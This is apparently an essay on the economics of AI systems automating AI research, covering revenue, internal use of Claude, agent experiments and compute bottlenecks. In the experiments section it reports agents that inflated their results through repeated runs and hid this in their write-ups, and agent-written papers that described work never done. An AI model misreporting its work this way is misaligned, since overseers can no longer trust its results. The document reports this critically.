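Other office work brings in much less revenue per person. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Anthropic's business product for something other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average. That is less than $900 a year, or 1.5 per cent of a $60,000 salary. The low figure could mean that revenue has a lot of room to grow, or that the product does little for most of these workers.

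The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* argues that to justify its valuation, Anthropic needs to expand as quickly in other fields as it did in coding. The article found promising early signs but also steep challenges. Because investors base the valuation on future sales across the economy, Anthropic is under pressure to give its models broad skills, even if its managers think research is the best use of AI.

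Developers also buy training material from many professions. Companies such as Mercor hire doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks and mark models' answers, and in October 2025 Mercor said it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day. Other suppliers build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. According to press reports from September 2025, Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of developers' total spending on data, so it is unclear how much of it goes to programming.

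Mechanize started by selling environments for software engineering to AI developers. Its founders want to automate all work, but the buyers were most willing to pay for coding.

OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, favouring office jobs that account for a lot of total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. At first the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 did so in 71 per cent.

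OpenAI followed the logic of directed technical change when it weighted jobs by their pay in its GDPval test. But a test costs very little compared with a training run, and a company may publish one mainly to impress customers. GDPval also gives the model clear instructions and the files it needs, whereas real employees often have to work out what their manager wants.

AI developers put so much effort into programming partly because models that write code can be sold to customers and can also help AI researchers, who spend much of their time writing and fixing code. Models are also unusually easy to train for programming, since a program can run their code and check whether it passes a set of tests. The developers' own engineers use the models every day and quickly find their faults.

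The growth of coding products is weak evidence about developers' priorities, because a company that wanted only to automate the economy and one that wanted only to automate its own research would both have started with coding. Spending on skills that serve only one of these purposes would be more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI have little need for nursing care plans in their own research, so buying nurses' expertise suggests that they expect revenue from a broad range of skills. Heavy internal use of AI, particularly when customers want the same chips, suggests that they also value research.

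### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before Claude Code came out in early 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the new code that Anthropic added to its own systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. In October, LeMagIT reported in the headline of an article on the company's prospectus that Claude now wrote 90 per cent of its own code (*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026).

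Anthropic reports that the typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the daily amount per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the trend is more informative than the level, and even the trend could change if staff gave Claude different work.

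The amount of computing involved has risen even faster. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to prospectus figures reported by Neely (2026) in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*. That is about one doubling a month. In April, the monthly value of this use passed Anthropic's spending on staff, excluding payment in shares.

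Neely points out that Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so these figures are not what it spent. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. If the same ratio applied inside the company, work worth $100 million at list prices would use about $15 million of compute. List prices also exaggerate growth in usage if staff move to a more expensive model. An employee who switched from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 but generated the same amount of text would appear to use two and a half times as much.

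But the retail value can be the right one for understanding a developer's choices, because a company short of chips gives up sales when it uses its own chips itself. A company with spare chips would give up much less.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning AI that writes code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at no more than 1 per cent. OpenAI did not disclose the actual figures, and the share might have risen from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, or from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on AI that does research is still small compared with spending on people and experiments. Whatever the figures, OpenAI shifted research compute from other uses to coding agents, which is stronger evidence that it finds them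 useful than a public statement would be.

### From code to research progress

Research has not necessarily increased eightfold along with the code, and Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were worth something to the company, but less than four years of an engineer's pay, so without Claude nobody would have spent that long on them.

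Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the increase in code implies, though not all his colleagues agree with him. In one extreme case, each experiment needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, making coding instant could at most double the number of experiments and the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase must include code that people would not have written before, or code that replaces other work.

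If code and other work can instead partly replace each other, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work yields about 2.8 times as much research. This figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the assumed formula and on whether the extra code was worth writing.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found problems with an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, which a larger sample would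 not fix.

METR later spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

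METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is also consistent with the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at the messier work that most customers would pay for.

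Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the removal means that the company controls the best evidence on its own progress. METR adds that much of the removed material could be interpreted in several ways.

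There is also a dispute about how much of the acceleration in AI development is due to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who work faster with AI need more compute to test their ideas, which gives the developer a strong reason to buy more. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by 46 per cent. If the developer also doubles its research compute, the total speed-up is 100 per cent. AI alone then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and Tadepalli concludes the same about Anthropic.

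One could still credit AI with the rest, since its help made the extra compute worth buying. But somebody has to pay for that compute, and this is what matters for the revenue loop. If Tadepalli is right, better AI researchers increase a developer's need for money.

### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic has told potential shareholders in a filing that its internal use of Claude speeds up development and that the gains compound. Mowshowitz considers this plan the core of the company's business. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which is roughly what one would expect from the models of competition.

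In early November Anthropic amended the prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met if progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expects from its next models. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), adds that Anthropic admitted it had previously failed to notice in time that its research had sped up greatly.

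Anthropic says none of its existing models has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. They can disagree because applying the test requires comparing today's progress with an estimated earlier trend and then judging what caused that progress.

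The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy, but the threat of lawsuits gives the company good reason to report past figures correctly. A warning that something "may" happen is weaker evidence, because a company also protects itself by listing risks that never materialise. In addition, the prospect of AI that builds better AI could attract buyers for Anthropic's shares. An analyst at Constellation Research describes the company's public writing on the subject as "marketing gold", and IT之家 notes that sceptics have the same concern about the prospectus.

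Forecasts by company leaders deserve similar caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both men know things that outsiders don't, but both also benefit if investors believe them. The computing their companies already use internally is better evidence that they take automating AI research seriously, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

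According to IT之家, Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge. Such a rule could slow AI self-improvement if research had to wait for human decisions, and competition would then make the rule harder to keep.

Some investors fund AI research before it leads to a broad product. Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google researchers founded to build AI that designs chips for AI, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superhuman AI, raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Anthropic raised far more, $30 billion, in a single round in February 2026 and said the money would pay for research,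 products and infrastructure. A young company without customers can concentrate entirely on research, but it has no sales to fall back on if investors lose confidence.

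## Experiments with AI systems doing AI research

A developer can spend its research money on hiring people or on running AI agents, which are AI systems that plan tasks, write code and carry out experiments by themselves. The developer doesn't pay agents a salary, but they use a lot of compute, and people have to check much of their work. Several experiments in 2026 tested what agents can do with a given budget.

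### The price of a faster training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) used the contest to compare people and agents by cost. It asked two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had sped up training by 9.8 per cent in total. They recalled spending about 24 hours on each, mostly on ideas that failed. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates for the other records and put the human effort at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost seems to have stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

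METR then gave agents based on six models up to five days and $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. It calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. If an agent's horizon is $3,000, a developer with $1,000 to spend would get more improvement from the agent than from people, but a developer with $10,000 would get more from people.

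The agents using GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent, as much as one or two typical human contributions.

The newer models were still finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same small gain, so each further improvement cost more than the last.

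The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human work, which METR considers very uncertain. For example, the estimate leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on, so the true cost could be much higher.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

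Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. The human price excludes compute because the two contributors spent only a few hundred dollars on it for each record. METR thinks that its agents used their 32 chips wastefully, but that fixing this would not change the horizons dramatically.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganised the loading of training data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of a research gain that remains after the whole development process. An agent can work without help and still have low closure if people reject most of its results.

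### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why an AI agent could beat people on a $1,000 budget but lose to them on a $10,000 one. It treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can reach them all.

Let *λ* be the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, *x* the spending on people and *y* the spending on agents. People find apples at a rate *p* and agents at a rate *q*. The fraction of apples still on the tree is then:

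*λ*e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*px*)

The first part is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and robots can reach 20 of them. For each $1,000 spent, robots pick half of the apples they can still reach, while people pick about 1 per cent of all the apples left on the tree. The first $1,000 yields 10 apples if spent on robots and one if spent on people. The next three rounds of $1,000 spent on robots yield 5, 2.5 and 1.25 apples. A fifth would yield only about 0.6, while people would now pick about 0.8, so the developer should switch to people after spending about $4,000. Another $4,000 spent on robots would yield little more than one apple.

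In the apple-picking model, running more copies of the same agent helps only briefly, because they all look for the same apples. A new AI model with a longer reach produces a burst of progress, but people then carry on at their old pace, and the developer has to pay for another AI model to get another burst. In the growth models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research for as long as developers use it.

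In this model, agents could sustain their own progress if enough undiscovered improvements lie just beyond what they can currently find. Each batch of improvements would then enable the next AI model to find a larger batch. Nobody knows how many such improvements there are.

The model also predicts that agents will do better where people have done less work. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on his own training code. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. METR's agents started from code that 38 people had worked on and that already included some AI contributions, so fewer easy improvements were left.

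Cunningham and Shetty give Muon as an example of a high apple. Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and people developed it while working on NanoGPT. It cut training time by 21 per cent, and several developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty also describe two AI contributions to the speedrun, each of which saved about 1 per cent.

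Real progress is probably smoother than the model suggests. Developers release models every few months, and human discoveries create new openings for agents. This may be why METR's assessment of Anthropic looks more favourable to AI than its NanoGPT experiment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. An agent can run out of ideas for one program while the company still has hundreds of others to improve.

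### Inventing a method

AI research involves more than making existing programs faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents running on two models to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

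On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, even though they wrote in their notes that this would be misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A developer that used these agents would have to pay skilled people to check every result, on top of the cost of compute.

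Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, so they no longer had to come up with the idea. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it did not match the original either. These models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

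### Research without a score

The agents in Epoch AI's test had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such target. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

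One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one of them, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did all of the engineering, however, repairing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the authors'.

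The agents' judgement was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts, rejected every one, and raised many of the same faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

A bigger budget would probably not have fixed either paper, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. R&D World reports that, unlike the first two agents, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

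Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a larger test in the natural sciences had a similar outcome. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories set 15 research problems and listed the conditions that a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 also failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting by their agents.

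In November 2026, METR added tasks that require judgement to its tests. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, although the models were still improving quickly at work that a program can check.

The more a developer's research needs such judgement, the more this weakness slows it down. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended and how much is improving a measured score. If most of it is improving a score, agents could do most of the work even if they can't write a good conference paper.

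### People working with AI

An experiment that tests agents alone can underestimate what AI adds to research, because developers can use people and agents together. In its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while agents do more and more of the work in between.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which trains a model further on new examples. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

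For a developer, this may be the most useful of these comparisons, because it shows how much a better model adds to the work of the same people. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would pay for itself on this task if it cost up to $540 more to run. The pilot had no group without AI and used a single task with an easily measured result, so the gain for a whole research job could be quite different.

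An earlier METR trial did compare work with and without AI. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant, because most recent figures for whole jobs rely on what people report.

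In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated their gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's research staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. In a separate question, only four of 18 Anthropic employees thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, even with three months of improvements to the software around it.

People overestimate how much AI speeds up their work partly because they do more of whatever it makes easy. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on experiments and 20 hours on charts, and AI lets her make charts ten times as fast. If she still spends 20 hours on each, she makes ten times as many charts. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 220 hours, so she can truthfully report working 5.5 times as fast. But her old workload would now take 22 hours instead of 40, which is only 1.8 times as fast, and she may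 have little use for the extra charts.

METR tried to address this in its survey by asking separately about speed and value, meaning what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable. This is better, but respondents still have to imagine what they would have done without AI. They may also remember how quickly AI wrote a program more clearly than how long they spent finding its mistakes.

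Output figures don't depend on people's memories, but they can still be inflated by less valuable work, such as extra charts. Kwa (2026) calculates from the rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. This estimate is disputed, and it assumes that each line of code is as good as before. Economists have to rely on such figures for now. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use engineers' reported gains when estimating whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

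### Where AI labour pays

The experiments suggest that agents are already worth paying for when a program can score their work quickly. Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests changes to code. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important part of the training software for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster and freed 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. The same share of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $70 million.

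Agents also save staff time on routine parts of model development. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's published 81-page document on the models' capabilities and risks does not mention this.

The latest models are improving quickly at such work. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gives each agent one chip and 24 hours of experiments to find a way of compressing a large file. It compares the results with those of an existing compression program that uses a neural network. Fable 5.1 produced a file about 9 per cent larger than that program's, at a cost of $274. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came within 1 per cent for $443, which would pay for about three hours of a researcher's time at METR's rate.

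Spending per task rose by 62 per cent between those two models. Ord has suggested that AI systems' costs may grow faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make them less competitive with people over time. The agent is still cheap at $443, but a developer might run thousands of copies.

A developer may have good reason to keep running agents long after people would be cheaper. If a training run costs $500 million, a method that makes it 1 per cent cheaper saves $5 million, so it hardly matters whether finding the method costs $2,500 or $50,000. Few people can do this work, and training more of them takes years, while a developer with enough chips can start more agents immediately. The expenditure horizon shows when people become cheaper, but a developer that can't hire them should keep paying for agents as long as each additional dollar saves at least a dollar.

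This calculation assumes that the improvement works on a large model, and many of the changes agents made to NanoGPT probably wouldn't. Muon shows that a discovery on a small model can carry over to a large one, but a developer can't be sure that a change will carry over without trying it. METR points out that testing a change to pre-training at full scale may take millions of dollars of compute.

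Developers therefore have a reason to direct agents towards problems where solutions are cheap to test, such as improving the instructions and tools around a finished model. This work can bring commercial returns immediately because it improves the product, but it may do less to produce the next big advance in training.

A test on NanoGPT takes less than two minutes, so GPT-5.5 was able to try about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. If each test cost $1 million, the same search would cost $650 million. A researcher who could pick the ten variants worth testing would save the developer $640 million. Expensive experiments therefore make good human judgement more valuable, even when agents can do all of the coding.

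## Statistical estimates of what limits AI research

A developer can start thousands of copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon, but the copies need chips to test their ideas. If experiments limit the pace of research, most of the copies will spend their time waiting for chips. Economists have looked for evidence of this limit in how developers spent their money over the past decade, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers.

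### Can researchers replace compute?

In a bakery with one oven, bakers and ovens are complements, because once the oven is full, another baker adds nothing. A dough mixer and a baker who kneads by hand are substitutes, because the owner can make the same amount of dough with more of one and less of the other. In AI research, labour might substitute for compute if researchers chose their experiments more carefully. But if every good idea eventually needs a compute-heavy test, the two are complements.

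The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a developer can substitute compute for researchers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If the elasticity is one, the developer uses twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget between the two as before. If it is above one, compute and researchers are substitutes, and the developer shifts spending towards compute. If it is zero, the developer needs a fixed amount of compute per researcher, so the mix doesn't change.

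Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They used 27 annual observations of individual companies from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves, a developer uses six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, so AI systems that do research might speed up progress a great deal on the chips a developer already has.

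Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Computing became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and compute are perfect complements.

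If labour and chips are substitutes, software progress can accelerate on fixed chips when *a* + *b* is greater than one in Jones's equation. If they are complements, extra AI labour soon adds nothing, so *b* alone has to exceed one for progress to accelerate. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

If research does need experiments of this size, more revenue may not help much either. A developer with 100 units of compute for research and 10 for its training run has enough for ten full-size experiments. If its budget doubles and it doubles both, it still has enough for only ten, because each full-size experiment now takes 20 units. To run more, it has to spend a larger share of its budget on research and limit the size of its next model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the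 number either, because they make experiments and final training runs more productive in the same proportion.

### Gaps in the spending data

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other samples and other ways of calculating the inputs, and the two versions disagreed every time. The disagreement therefore comes from how each version describes research, and the data are too poor to show which description is right.

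The biggest gap in the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Josh You of Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year, although the two sources probably draw the line between research and training differently. An error of the same size for every company and year would not affect the estimated elasticities. But if the ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

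One reason to distrust that estimate is that the regression behind it uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, but the research compute figures are just training compute divided by three. The two move together by construction, which leaves little for prices to explain. An elasticity near zero may reflect the lack of separate data on research compute as much as the way research works.

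Other inputs are also rough. The wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from company accounts, but most of the other wages came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The headcounts include people who don't do research. Excitement about AI may have raised both wages and chip purchases, in which case the higher wages did not cause the purchases. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so the estimates show how companies traded off compute against people.

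In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also consider the evidence mixed on whether compute limits AI research. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already use very small models to make some predictions about larger ones, and further research might improve these predictions. AI systems doing research would need fewer large experiments if they were good at making such predictions.

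A developer could learn much more about what limits its research by randomly varying how much labour and compute each research team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. If they expected 10 per cent more progress from either alone but 80 per cent more from both, labour and compute would be strong complements.

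### How fast algorithms improve

To judge what research effort achieves, economists also need to know how fast algorithms are improving. They can't observe this directly, so they usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement they expect from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a plausible range of roughly two- to sixfold. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. For model development as a whole, including training after pre-training, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold and another of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

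MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, about 60-fold per year. It tracks the least training compute that any model has so far used to reach a given score. This is a useful measure of how quickly followers can catch up. Followers can study the leader's model or train on its answers, but the leader has no such help with its next model, so its own progress may be much slower.

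Part of what these estimates call algorithmic progress may also be better data, which developers can buy directly with revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If a developer pays doctors and programmers to write better training examples, its models improve without any more training compute, and the usual method counts the improvement as algorithmic progress.

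### Methods that work best at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind these gains, which the 2024 study had put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements, such as newer optimisers and activation functions. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main earlier design for language models. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to only about 76-fold.

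The rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs over a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, of which more than ten came from the Transformer and the new rule.

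Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single invention of this kind can look like a steady stream of inventions. A new method might be twice as efficient as the old one on a small budget, four times as efficient on a budget 100 times larger, and eight times as efficient on a budget 100 times larger again. A developer that keeps increasing its budget would then appear to double its algorithmic efficiency repeatedly, even if its researchers discovered nothing more. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect in a series of increasingly large modern models, whose efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

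If this is right, much of the progress that statistical estimates attribute to researchers came from larger budgets. A developer that stopped buying compute would lose the direct benefit of bigger models and much of the apparent improvement in algorithms. It might also overlook an advance as important as the Transformer, because a method that works best at scale can look unimpressive in a small test. This makes it more likely that AI progress depends on revenue, and less likely that AI researchers could keep accelerating it on a fixed stock of chips.

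The extrapolation is long, though, since some of the runs behind it used about a millionth of the compute of the 2023 models. The exact total is also sensitive to how the LSTM's performance scales. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that changes in how methods scale were negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, did not have enough data to test this.

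Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and could not test methods that developers keep secret. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Amodei has said that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. Researchers may also have found methods that favour large budgets only because their budgets were growing.

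### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to find out how much AI would have to help its own development for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute. Such acceleration requires the product of three elasticities to exceed one: how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, research effort to capability, and capability to algorithmic efficiency.

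The return to research is the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, including the direct effect of earlier discoveries. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests in one score. Across models, a doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. On the scale they use, this is an elasticity of 6.5. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration if:

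1 × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. When algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. In the past, developers achieved this while tripling their research effort by adding staff and chips. For progress to continue at the same pace without those additions, the seven-point rise alone would have to triple research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent a point.

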